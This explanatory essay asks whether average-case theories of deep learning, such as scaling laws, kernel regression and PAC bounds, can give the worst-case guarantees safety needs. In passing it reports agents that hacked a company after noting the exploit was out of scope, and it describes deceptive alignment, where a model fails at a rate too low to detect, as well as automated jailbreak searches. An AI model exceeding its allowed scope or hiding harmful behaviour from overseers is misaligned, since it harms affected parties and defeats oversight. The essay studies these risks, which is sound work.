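# Average-case theories of deep learning and the worst-case guarantees that safety needs

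## Average performance, rare failures and what a guarantee says

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence, from image classifiers to chatbots. Engineers take a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters), and use an algorithm to adjust the weights until the network does well on a set of examples. Deep learning theory tries to describe this process mathematically and predict its outcome. Most of its predictions concern averages, such as a network's error on a typical input or the usual course of a training run.

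AI safety research often needs worst-case guarantees, which are statements that hold for every input, or every distribution of inputs, in a stated set. If a system could cause a disaster with one action, its worst behaviour matters more than its typical behaviour, and a network can perform very well on average while failing on some input that nobody tried. Average-case predictions are much easier to obtain, but it is hard to know how much we can infer from them about the worst case.

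### How training aims at an average

Four things make up a deep learning system, according to Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*: an architecture f(x; θ), which turns an input x into an output using the weights θ; a dataset; an objective; and a learning rule. The objective rests on a loss ℓ, a number that measures how far the network's output lies from the right answer y on one example. Engineers would like to minimise the expected loss,

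L(θ) = E[ℓ(f(x; θ), y)],

where E stands for the average over everything the data source could produce. They cannot compute that, so they average over the examples they have. The learning rule then updates the weights again and again:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)).

Here the gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step in the opposite direction.

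A rare failure has little effect on this procedure. Suppose one input in a billion leads to an output whose loss is a thousand times the usual figure. That input raises the average loss by about one part in a million. If the training data don't contain it, it adds nothing to the gradient, and the network's behaviour on it depends on how the weights fit other examples. That behaviour is often fine, because networks generalise well, but a low average loss is no evidence either way. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, starts from the observation that training for average performance can fail to control the probability of harmful tail events.

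Theory, like practice, focuses on the average case. Older learning theory offered clean guarantees for simple systems, but neural networks learn better than those guarantees can explain. The newer work that Simon and colleagues survey aims for accurate average-case predictions rather than rigorous worst-case bounds. They regard this as a strength and compare it with statistical mechanics. That theory describes a gas well without following each molecule, and physicists seldom need to know what a single molecule does.

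### Averages over what, worst cases over what

People who quote an average often don't say what it is taken over. Engineers who test one finished network on fresh data are averaging over inputs. An average can also be taken over sampled outputs, because a language model draws its answers at random and a fixed query produces a given behaviour only with some probability, called the elicitation probability. Theorists also average over the datasets that might have come from the same source, or over training runs that start from different random weights. None of these averages can substitute for another. For example, a training recipe that produces a safe network in 99 runs out of 100 has a good average over runs, but the network from the remaining run is still unsafe to deploy.

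Worst-case guarantees also differ in what they cover. Some cover every input in a set, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. Others cover every distribution in a set and limit the expected error under the least favourable one, though the network may still do badly on individual inputs from that distribution. A guarantee against an adversary, who studies the network and then picks the input, depends on how much time, computing power and access that person has.

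A bound that holds for every input in a set also bounds the average over that set, but the reverse does not follow without further assumptions. A bound on the set does not cover anything outside it. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a system meets a specification. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), it gives a 100% guarantee only under specified assumptions, and current methods cannot give strong assurances of this kind about the behaviour of the most advanced systems.

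### Failure as a probability

To reason about rare disasters one needs a definition of failure that a calculation can use. The Alignment Research Center supplies one with the example of an AI engineering assistant M, which receives a project description x and suggests an action M(x). A catastrophe detector C is a function that returns 1 if the action is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. For inputs from a distribution D, the quantity of interest is

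P(C(M(x)) = 1), with x drawn from D.

The Center sets aside the detector's own errors at first, and admits that nobody yet knows how to build a good one.

Researchers choose different definitions of catastrophe. The Center uses the word only for behaviour that must never occur in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth, and does not include a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable error, with a car crash as the standard example. The same car would have very different probabilities of catastrophic failure under the two definitions.

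D is also a choice. It can describe inputs from ordinary users or from a red team, a group that deliberately hunts for failures. A red team that never finds a catastrophic input may still have had a small, well-defined probability of finding one. If that probability is exactly zero, no input the team could have produced sets off the detector, so the statement is a worst-case guarantee over those inputs.

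When it is merely small, the number of uses decides what happens. If each query fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly 1 − e^(−pn). For p = 10⁻⁹, one in a billion, this gives:

| Queries | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 9.5% |
| 1 billion | 63% |
| 10 billion | 99.995% |

The top and bottom of this table differ in scale about as much as testing and use do. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) contrasts the thousands or even millions of inputs in a typical evaluation with the billions a system may meet after release. A tester who tries a million queries will therefore almost always miss a failure that the public will probably see. Treating failures as independent is an idealisation. If they cluster, because many users paste in the same prompt, the expected number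 of failures stays the same but the chance of seeing none goes up.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, warns that rare failures can accumulate into substantial risk at scale. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, notes that a 99.9% success rate on a benchmark is excellent in most of AI, but a safety claim has to rule out the remaining 0.1%. He compares AI with commercial aviation, where designers aim to keep catastrophic failures below 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour. At that limit, a fleet flying ten million hours a year would have a catastrophic failure about once a century. Navaie does not adopt this number as a target for AI, because the field lacks the accident statistics, well-defined failure modes and stable conditions that make it meaningful for aircraft.

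Rare failures could also be deliberate. Deceptive alignment is the hypothesised case of a model that behaves well in training in order to act differently later. Such a model would not need to tell training from use. The Alignment Research Center points out that it could act harmfully at a constant rate, low enough to escape notice during training but high enough to succeed eventually, because a model spends far more time in use than in training.

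### Low stakes and high stakes

There are many settings in which none of this should worry anyone much. A film recommender that suggests something dull has cost a viewer an evening; the engineers collect the complaint, retrain, and the error rate falls. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls a setting low-stakes if it takes many bad actions to bring about an unacceptable outcome. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.)

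Alignment researchers state the guarantee more formally. Suppose a system makes T decisions in a row, ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and k is the number of decisions made before engineers can retrain on the results. They aim for a total shortfall, compared with a system that always acts as intended, that grows no faster than ρk√T, so that the average shortfall per decision shrinks like ρk/√T. With a million decisions, k = 1 and ρ at one cent, the total comes to something like ten dollars. But if a single decision can lose everything, the bound is at least as large as that loss, so it guarantees nothing. The proofs of such bounds also require a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which neural networks do not have. Expecting neural networks to behave similarly is an empirical bet, though a reasonable one on current evidence.

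Retraining also makes distribution shift (a difference between the inputs in training and those in use) tolerable in a low-stakes setting. The system does badly for a while on the new inputs and then adapts. In a high-stakes setting, nobody can wait for it to adapt. The debate sketch loses two premises in that setting: low stakes, by definition, and the claim that the error rate will stay steady through deployment, which relied on continued training. An average also lets good results offset bad ones, but some errors cannot be offset. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of a car, which cannot compensate for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Its remedy is an agent that asks a human mentor for help in unfamiliar situations and needs the mentor less as it learns.

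Even if safeguards kept any single AI decision from doing much damage, things could still deteriorate through thousands of small changes that no human understood. Average performance itself would then be bad, and the problem would be that people could not measure it.

### Reasons for assuming the worst

Proponents of worst-case guarantees argue that a powerful system that fails may do permanent damage before anyone can retrain it. They conclude that good average behaviour on the training distribution is not enough, and that the system must never fail too badly, even in new conditions or with small probability. This standard still allows ordinary mistakes. Proponents distinguish benign failures, in which a system encounters something unfamiliar and performs poorly, from malign ones, in which it stays competent but works toward a goal nobody intended. They think eliminating every benign failure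 is neither necessary nor possible.

Malign failures may be more tractable. Training makes a part of a network competent only if that part does something on the training data, so the machinery behind a malign failure should already be running during training, where researchers could look for it. The line between malign failures and ordinary errors is not always clear. A system that searches hard for the plan that best satisfies a slightly mistaken estimate of human preferences has made only a small error, yet it is working against people. Sceptics add that even if researchers found many malign failures this way, they would have no strong argument that they had found them all.

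There are other, quite different reasons for assuming the worst, and people tend to confuse them. A hostile AI that submits plans for review will choose one whose flaw the reviewers miss, even if few such plans exist. A training algorithm is not an opponent in this way, so if half of the networks it could find were safe, the chance of getting a safe one would be about half, and pessimism would need a separate argument that most of them are unsafe. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message because a scheme that is secure under that assumption is also secure in easier conditions. Some people work on bad scenarios because, although each of a hundred mishaps is unlikely, the chance of avoiding all of them is not high.

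These differences affect how to answer the objection that a scenario is far-fetched. The objection carries little weight when there is an opponent, who is looking for exactly such scenarios. The cryptographer can accept it. The person with the list of a hundred mishaps can accept it for each one, but is concerned with their total probability.

*The Alignment Trap*, a 2025 preprint, relies on the opponent argument. Programmers accept the sorting algorithm Quicksort, which is slow in the worst case but very fast on average, because their data rarely trigger the worst case. The preprint argues that a capable AI system with misaligned goals would seek out the bad cases, turning every deployment into a worst-case scenario. That follows if the system's goals already conflict with people's. For a system that merely makes errors, accepting rare bad cases may be sensible.

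Assuming the worst about everything is also self-defeating in machine learning, because the no-free-lunch theorem rules out a single learning strategy that generalises on completely arbitrary data. Researchers have to decide which part of the problem to treat pessimistically, and critics of worst-case thinking expect most such choices to make the problem impossible to solve.

### The dispute over the long tail

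People disagree about how much of the danger from AI lies in rare events. Those who say most of it does sometimes use the example of a fire insurer. Suppose the probability density of a claim of size x falls off as x^(−k), with k between 1 and 2. Every claim is finite, but the average claim is infinite because very large fires do not become rare fast enough. If the insurer studies each fire and prevents that kind in future, it can eliminate 95% of fires and still face an infinite expected loss. On this view, fixing problems as they appear cannot deal with a long tail.

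No insurer can lose more than the value of everything it covers, so the average loss is finite. Defenders of the argument concede this and argue from the number of possible rare events instead of their size. If a self-driving car has a hundred subsystems and any six can together cause a failure, there are more than a billion combinations, and fixing one does not fix the others. But a large number of possible failures does not imply a high probability of failure. Accidents with self-driving cars have looked more like single misjudgements, such as mistaking a woman pushing a bicycle for a woman riding one, and big software companies create enormous value with products they fix as complaints come in.

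The disagreement about AI catastrophes is narrower. Optimists doubt that a system could cause an existential catastrophe by blundering, because it would have to pursue the catastrophe competently in unprecedented circumstances, and a system that generalises that well should also cope with odd corner cases. Pessimists answer that a system's abilities may generalise while its goals do not. Großmann recounts a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. One agent recorded that the exploit was outside its intended scope, then went ahead because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The agents skilfully pursued an end nobody had asked for, which fits the pessimists' description, though one incident is little evidence of how often to expect another.

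### Less than a guarantee

Several safety researchers think safety does not require a guarantee. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices accept some risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers in such industries must make a safety case that their product stays below a maximum risk threshold. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single extremely dependable technique exists, and recommends defence in depth instead of searching for one. In defence in depth, several imperfect protections back one another up.

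Three checks that each miss 1% of dangerous outputs would together miss one in a million if they failed independently, but if they all miss the same 1%, the three catch no more than one would. An adversary would look for the outputs that all three miss.

Someone also has to show that the system stays under the threshold. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can do this for a general-purpose system, because its possible inputs are effectively unlimited. He settles for making safety claims easier to check, much as clinical trials improve medicine without covering every patient. A million tests without a failure don't support the claim that a system never fails, or even the weaker claim that it fails less than once in a billion uses.

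### Prediction, explanation and control

A theory of deep learning can serve three aims, and achieving one does not mean achieving the others. One aim is prediction, which means stating in advance what a measurement will show. Simon and colleagues give the choice of learning rate as an example. Under the standard way of setting up a network, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider, so engineers would have to search for it again at each size. Under a different scaling rule, the maximal update parameterization, the best rate stays nearly constant, so they can find it on a small network, which takes less compute to train, and use it on a large one. The mathematics strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and theorists have only partly explained why the method works so well at practical widths.

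Explaining a network's behaviour means identifying what inside the network produces it. Many image classifiers, for example, contain units that respond to edges at a particular angle. A researcher who finds the weights responsible and traces how later layers combine edges into shapes has explained part of how the network recognises a cat. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes interpretability researchers, who seek explanations, from most machine learning researchers, who seek predictions. Accurate prediction is useful without an explanation but is not the same as understanding, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). Detail alone isn't understanding either. A complete record of every input, weight and gradient would describe a network exactly but would be useless for many open problems, according to *Not All Explanations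 for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025).

Control means intervening on a system so that its behaviour stays within bounds. The simplest case is an agent that can carry out only actions from an approved list. If deleting a database is not on the list and the software enforces the list, the agent will not delete the database on any input, including inputs no tester has imagined. We can know this without a theory of the network. But the guarantee limits only which kinds of action the agent can take, so an agent whose only approved action is sending email can still send a disastrous one.

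## What average-case theories of deep learning predict

Theorists of deep learning mostly want to predict how training will go and how well the trained network will perform on average. They can now predict some quantities to within 1%. Limiting an agent to a list of approved actions, by contrast, requires no theory of the network inside it.

### Learning mechanics

In an April 2026 survey, Simon and colleagues proposed calling this work learning mechanics. In physics, mechanics describes how forces move objects. Similarly, gradients move a network's weights through the space of possible settings during training. The researchers argue that a science of this motion is emerging, and they offer five lines of evidence.

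Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. If they remove every nonlinear step from a network, the equations show it learning the strongest patterns in the data first and weaker ones later, as real networks tend to do. Theorists can also let a network's width, the number of units in each layer, grow to infinity, so that only the units' collective behavior matters. Other findings are more empirical. Test loss and a few other measurements follow simple laws. Theorists can separate and predict the effects of settings that engineers used to tune by trial and error. Networks with different designs also often end up alike. For example, image generators with quite different architectures produce almost identical pictures from the same random noise.

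Theorists usually predict coarse summaries of the whole system, such as sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss surface curves in its most curved direction. When a typical network is trained on the full dataset at every step with learning rate η, the sharpness climbs and then hovers near 2/η. This limit comes from how gradient descent behaves on a parabola. If the loss along one direction is ½λw², its gradient is λw, so each step multiplies w by (1 − ηλ). Once the curvature λ exceeds 2/η, that factor drops below −1 and w swings back and forth in ever larger jumps. In a real network the surface isn't a perfect parabola, and the swings push the weights towards flatter regions, which holds the sharpness near 2/η. Theorists can therefore predict where the sharpness of a surface with millions of dimensions will settle from the learning rate alone, but they can't use it to predict what the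 network will output for a given input.

Simon and colleagues chose to work with aggregate statistics because they prefer average-case accuracy, though they note that most aggregate statistics obey no simple law. One of the seven qualities they want from the theory is that it be "humble", meaning that theorists should state where it fails as clearly as what it describes. They expect it to break down in many small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple picture elsewhere. They are thinking mainly of unusual networks and training set-ups. But an attacker who searches for an input that breaks a network is also handcrafting a special case, so these failures matter more for safety than for most engineering.

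Their claims about safety are modest. They argue that governments will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can clearly describe, and that a good theory would identify the variables that matter. They hope to give firmer foundations to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to find out what computations a trained network performs. They also think a human-readable theory would help people oversee AI systems that do much of the research themselves. They don't claim such a theory would bound any system's behaviour. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology, the level furthest from their own. Many of the failures that worry safety researchers occur at that level.

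### Scaling laws

The most useful predictions so far concern test loss, the average loss on examples that the network did not see in training. As engineers enlarge a language model or train it on more data, its test loss falls along a smooth curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α).

Here C is the size of the model, the amount of data or the amount of computation. L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, A sets the height of the curve above the floor, and α sets how quickly the curve falls. Researchers usually choose these last three values to fit the measured losses of a series of small models, rather than deriving them from theory. They then use the fitted curve to predict the loss of a model much larger than any in the series.

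Some of these forecasts are very accurate. *Predict before you train* (2026) fits a law for models trained on particle-physics data, using 136 combinations of computing budget and model size, each with at most 3 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. It then tests the law's forecasts by training five more models with up to 113 times as much computation as the largest run in the fit. The average error was 0.26%, and the largest was 0.66%.

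Other forecasts go wrong because researchers choose the wrong curve. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits curves to the five smallest models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters) in Pythia, a public family of language models, and forecasts the loss of the larger ones. A curve without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the 12-billion-parameter model (nats are the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). Adding a floor cut the average error on the larger models from 22% to 6% with one version of the training data, and from 22% to 10% with a version without duplicate documents. Leaving out the floor can also make the fitted exponent less than half its correct value, according to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026).

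*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that even with the right curve, uncertainty about the exponent α widens the forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the largest test run. If the fitted exponent is off by 0.01, the forecast of the excess loss, the part above the floor, is off by about 5% for a model 100 times larger and by about 10% for one 10,000 times larger. Changes in the data or the training method can also alter the curve. Researchers still disagree about how far to trust laws fitted to very small models. An earlier survey called such estimates unreliable and hard to reproduce, while *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that they hold even at a few million parameters if researchers tune each run rigorously and extrapolate with care.

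A model's size N and the number of training tokens D (tokens are the word fragments a language model reads) both affect its loss. The standard formula, known as the Chinchilla law, treats their effects as independent:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, measured the loss across a grid of models at Meta and found that the effects interact: increasing size and data together lowers the loss by more than the separate terms allow. They raise the sum of the first two terms to a power k, which leaves the Chinchilla law as the special case k = 1. On their own grid the best fit was k ≈ 0.31. They fitted both laws to the cheaper runs and forecast the rest, with these average errors:

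| Runs forecast | Chinchilla law | Law with k |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the fitted range | 0.81% | 0.33% |
| Larger models | 0.83% | 0.39% |
| More data | 1.44% | 0.58% |
| Larger models and more data | 5.17% | 0.70% |

The Chinchilla law fits the inside of the grid almost perfectly but is off by more than 5% in the far corner, so a good fit to existing runs is weak evidence about runs outside their range. But the last row is based on only three models, and on a second, larger grid the two laws did about equally well there, with errors of 2.46% and 2.31%.

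Accurate forecasts don't mean that the fitted numbers describe anything real. On the second grid, the floor E came out at 0.45 under one law and 0.03 under the other. Videau and colleagues explain that none of the runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how much of it is floor. At ten times the computation of any run on that grid, the two laws' recommended numbers of training tokens per parameter also differ roughly tenfold.

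A theory should explain where the exponents come from. Simon and colleagues list this as an open problem and say that nobody can yet predict the exponents reliably across realistic settings. They cite one recent advance, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026). Its three-step derivation covers the case in which data, not model size, limits performance.

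Words far apart in a text are only weakly related. If the correlation between tokens n places apart shrinks like n^(−β), and random noise in a sample of P tokens shrinks like P^(−1/2), then a model can detect correlations only up to the distance at which the two are equal, n* = P^(1/(2β)). As the model looks back over more tokens, its uncertainty about the next one falls towards a floor like n^(−γ). Setting n = n* gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

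Both γ and β are properties of the text. For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185 ± 0.013. For a set of Wikipedia articles, they got 0.141 ± 0.025. The learning curves of the models they trained agreed with both exponents within the error bars. With exponents this small, halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as much data for TinyStories and about 140 times as much for the Wikipedia articles.

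The result has limits. There are too many possible phrases to measure γ by counting them, so the researchers estimated it from trained networks and checked that several kinds of network gave the same value. The derivation also assumes that a model quickly learns to use any correlation it can detect, which they expect to be false of shallow networks. Their tests involved distances of a few tens of tokens, whereas the largest commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can process more than 100,000 at once. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also finds power laws, nearly as clean, in models trained on random walks, so they are not specific to language.

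All these forecasts concern a loss averaged over a huge number of tokens. Suppose a model's loss is 2 nats and an excellent forecast is accurate to 0.5%, or 0.01 nats. If the model makes a terrible mistake on one token in a million, and each mistake adds 10 nats to that token's loss, the average rises by 0.00001 nats, a thousandth of the forecast's error. Two models that fit the same scaling law equally well could therefore make such mistakes at very different rates.

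### Kernel regression, one mode at a time

Kernel regression, an older learning method, allows a more detailed calculation. It predicts the answer for a new input from the answers to similar training inputs. A function called the kernel measures the similarity, and an optional penalty called the ridge discourages the method from fitting the training data too closely. The method matters for deep learning because, under one standard way of setting the initial weights, a very wide network barely changes its internal features during training and behaves like kernel regression.

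Every kernel has a set of basic patterns, its eigenmodes, and any target function is a mixture of them, much as a sound is a mixture of pure tones. Each mode i has an eigenvalue λᵢ, which measures how readily the kernel picks it up, and the target contains an amount vᵢ of it. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, calculate the expected error from these numbers. With n training examples and ridge δ, one first finds the number κ that solves

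n = Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) + δ/κ.

Each mode then has a learnability sᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), which runs from 0 (not learned at all) to 1 (fully learned). If the training answers contain random noise of variance ε², the expected squared error on new inputs is

error = [n / (n − Σᵢ sᵢ²)] × [Σᵢ (1 − sᵢ)² vᵢ² + ε²].

The first bracket is an overfitting factor that is always at least 1. It multiplies the second bracket, which is the sum of the noise and the parts of the target that the method has missed.

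With 100 modes of equal eigenvalue, 50 examples, no noise and no ridge, the equation for κ becomes 50 = 100 × λ/(λ + κ), so every mode has learnability 0.5. The sum of the squared learnabilities is 100 × 0.25 = 25, and the overfitting factor is 50/(50 − 25) = 2. Before applying that factor, the error is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 of the target's variance, so the expected error is half the variance. This is what one would expect, since 50 examples can determine only half of 100 unknown quantities.

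With unequal eigenvalues, the expected error depends heavily on the target. Suppose 10 of the 100 modes have eigenvalue 100 and the other 90 have eigenvalue 1, again with 50 examples. Solving for κ gives about 1.24. The strong modes then have learnability 0.99 and the weak ones 0.45, and the overfitting factor is about 2.2. If the target consists only of strong modes, the expected error is about 0.03% of its variance. If it consists only of weak modes, the error is about 69%. The learnabilities add up to 50, as in the first example. Simon, Dickens and colleagues prove that without a ridge they add up to the number of examples for any kernel, so a kernel that is better at some functions has to be worse at others.

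The theory can also predict failure. A programmer can write one line of code that decides whether a string of 31 bits contains an odd or even number of ones. But for any kernel that treats all directions alike, including those of ordinary fully connected networks, the expected error on this task after n training examples is at least (1 − n/2³⁰)² of the variance. With a million examples, that is still more than 99.8%.

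The error formula relies on an assumption, supported by experiments but unproven, that replacing the kernel's features with independent random numbers from a bell curve doesn't change the result. To test the formula, the researchers trained networks with four hidden layers of 500 units on artificial problems and on pairs of classes from two standard image collections, and the measured errors followed the predicted curves closely. In one experiment the agreement held even for networks only 20 units wide. The main gap between this theory and modern practice is that large networks do change their internal features as they learn. Simon and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 survey that linearised theories of this kind often overestimate how much data a network needs.

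The formula gives an average over test inputs and over possible training sets from the same source. Simon, Dickens and colleagues also derived a quantity closer to robustness, the average squared gradient of the learned function, which measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. In this setting, neither the theory nor the experiments showed the effect many researchers suspect, that learned functions inevitably become steep, and so easy to attack, when inputs have many dimensions. But an attacker looks for the steepest point, and a function with a small average gradient can still be very steep in a few places. Simon, Dickens and colleagues think their tools could help safety more directly through toy problems that test whether a kernel method learns the function people want or a simpler, undesirable one.

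### Carrying a learning rate from small networks to large ones

The maximal update parameterization, the scaling rule that lets engineers tune a learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one, also comes from the theory of wide networks. Theorists write each setting as a fixed number multiplied by a power of the width, such as η = η₀ × width^c for the learning rate, and ask which powers keep training well behaved as the width goes to infinity. According to Simon and colleagues, under every choice that keeps training from stalling or diverging, the network's internal features either stay frozen, as in kernel regression, or change by a meaningful amount. The maximal update parameterization is the choice that lets them change. Experiments with language models of different widths, trained on the same Wikipedia text, confirmed that the learning rate carries over. Theorists have since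 extended the approach to networks of different depths. Engineers can use the rule to predict which learning rate will give the large network its lowest average loss. The rule doesn't predict particular outputs, and the learning rate that minimises average loss may not minimise rare failures.

### Bounds over distributions are still bounds on averages

The best-known framework in classical learning theory, PAC ("probably approximately correct"), bounds an error rate, which is an average over inputs. People call PAC bounds worst-case because they hold for any input distribution, including the least favourable one.

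The simplest example is a test set. Suppose engineers try a finished network on m independent cases that played no part in its training. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by t or more:

P(|measured − true| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2mt²).

With a million cases and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.05 and t = √(ln 40 / 2,000,000) ≈ 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points. If the network gets 1% of the test cases wrong, its true error rate lies between 0.86% and 1.14%, with 95% confidence. The calculation uses no theory of deep learning and works for any network and any distribution, as long as the test cases are independent and come from the same source as the inputs that the error rate is meant to describe.

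The calculation doesn't predict whether the network will fail on any single input. A network with a 1% error rate might fail at random, or it might fail every time on one question and others like it. Someone about to ask that question can't learn from the interval that the network will fail, even though the interval is correct.

Bounds that use training examples instead of fresh ones are harder to obtain, because training picks out a network that does well on exactly those examples. Theorists handle this by requiring the bound to hold at once for every function the network could have become. If there are H such functions, t grows to √(ln(2H/0.05)/(2m)). A network with a million weights, each stored in 32 bits, could become up to 2^32,000,000 different functions. With a million training examples, t comes to about 3.3. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is true but uninformative.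 Gaps like this between guarantee and practice are one reason theorists turned to average-case predictions. Cleverer ways to count functions give smaller numbers, but they would still bound an average over inputs.

### Mistake bounds

Another branch of learning theory, online learning, doesn't rely on averages. Examples arrive one at a time, and an opponent may choose them. The learner predicts each answer and then finds out whether it was right. A mistake bound limits the total number of errors on any sequence of examples.

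For example, suppose the right answer is "yes" whenever a number reaches a hidden threshold, and the threshold has 1,024 possible values. The opponent asks about the middle of the remaining range and declares the learner's prediction wrong, whatever it was. Each mistake halves the range, so the opponent can force 10 mistakes. A learner that always predicts the answer that the larger half of the remaining values gives never makes more than 10. This number is the Littlestone dimension of the set of rules. In general, it is the depth of the deepest complete tree of yes-or-no questions in which every path of answers agrees with some rule in the set. If the threshold can be any real number, the opponent can keep halving the range forever, so there is no mistake bound. A low average error is much easier to guarantee. With random examples, as PAC theory assumes, a few hundred are enough to get the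 error rate below 1% even when the threshold can be any real number.

Even so, a mistake bound limits only the number of errors, so one of the ten could be a catastrophe. The learner also has to find out the right answer after every prediction.

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, ask whether engineers could use mistake bounds to predict how reliably a language model will handle dangerous requests. They treat the model's reply as a series of yes-or-no predictions about whether each token belongs in it, and count a mistake whenever a prediction disagrees with the safest reply. They assume that training has made the model able to produce this safest reply. The best possible bound is then the Littlestone dimension of the set of safe replies, so an engineer who knew that number would know the maximum number of mistakes a reply could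 contain.

Under standard hardness conjectures, no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the Littlestone dimension or even approximate it to within a constant factor. Spelda and Stritecky conclude that the dimension can't be used to show that a reply will be safe before the model has produced it and someone has inspected it. They see an advantage in this, because attackers can't compute the dimension either and so can't predictably break the model's alignment, provided that developers keep the safe replies from them. Ordinary users still get a model that testing and repair have made safer.

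The negative half of the argument is more convincing than the hopeful half. An attacker doesn't need a mistake bound and can just try prompts until one works. Spelda and Stritecky describe automated searches that find strings of text which make a model comply with harmful requests, and the same strings often work on other models. But the negative half is also narrower than the word "unpredictable" suggests. The hardness results show that no fast method works for every possible set of rules, but a particular set might be easy. A known bound would also be a poor measure of harm because it would count wrong tokens, and a reply can differ from the safest one in most of its words and be harmless, or differ in a single number and be deadly. Engineers can still run the model on a million requests and measure its average failure rate to within 0.14 percentage points.

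## What an average can and cannot say about rare events

A failure probability is itself an average, because the catastrophe detector C returns only 1 or 0. If a network M fails on three inputs out of a thousand, the average of C over those thousand inputs is 0.003. In general,

P(C(M(x)) = 1) = E[C(M(x))], with x drawn from D.

A failure rate is an average, so a theory of averages could in principle predict a rate of one in a billion. Existing theories predict the average of some other quantity, usually the loss, and their errors, though small compared with the loss, are far larger than one in a billion. Their predictions are also for the distribution that the training data came from, which may differ from that of the data the network is used on.

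### How precise the average has to be

Scaling-law forecasts can't reveal rare errors, because such errors barely change the average loss. An error that costs 20 nats once in a billion tokens adds only 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats to it. (A loss of 20 nats means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about two in a billion.)

Predicting the average of C instead of the loss solves only part of the problem. For rare failures, the ratio between the predicted and the true rate matters more than the difference. Nobody could use a theory that predicted every failure rate to within 0.0001 to tell a rate of 10⁻⁹ from a rate of 10⁻⁵, even though that accuracy would be superb by ordinary standards. Squared error, the usual way to score predictions, depends only on the difference. If the true rate is 10⁻⁹, a prediction of 10⁻⁶ is a thousand times too high but has a squared error of only about 10⁻¹²,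 and a prediction of zero has an even smaller one.

*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center, describes scoring estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true rate p and an estimate q, the loss is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, so it depends only on the ratio. When p is 10⁻⁹, an estimate of 10⁻⁶ gives a loss of 5.9, an estimate of 10⁻¹² gives 992, and an estimate of zero gives an infinite loss. The loss penalizes an underestimate more than an overestimate by the same factor, which suits safety work, where underestimating a danger is the worse mistake.

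Summaries of a network's internal values have the same problem. One approach approximates these values with a simple probability distribution, chosen to minimise the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are on average. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of an internal feature that represents "lethality". It might reveal a lot about the chance of a catastrophe but be almost useless for describing typical inputs, so a summary chosen for its average fit could omit it. The Center wants a measure more sensitive to differences in catastrophe probability, and lists defining one as a major open question.

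### Markov's inequality

Some bounds lead from an average to a tail without any theory of deep learning. The simplest is Markov's inequality, which holds for any quantity X that is never negative:

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a.

If X is at least a in some fraction of cases, those cases alone contribute at least that fraction times a to the average. The fraction therefore can't be larger than E[X]/a.

With an average loss of 2 nats, at most 10% of tokens can have a loss of 20 nats or more. Lowering that bound to one in a billion would require an average loss of 2 × 10⁻⁸ nats. No language model will achieve that, because text is partly unpredictable and the loss has a floor. The 10% bound is also the tightest that the average alone can give, since a model with a loss of 20 nats on a tenth of all tokens and zero on the rest has an average of 2. No real model behaves like this, but knowing only the average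 isn't enough to rule it out.

Markov's inequality works much better when applied to average harm. Suppose an AI agent does one cent of damage per task on average, and a catastrophe costs ten million dollars. Then at most one task in a billion can end in catastrophe. But if a catastrophe does happen once in a billion tasks, it accounts for the whole cent. An engineer who measures the damage over a million tasks will almost certainly see no catastrophe, so her measured average will leave out its contribution. The inequality applies to the true average, which she can't know without already knowing something about the tail.

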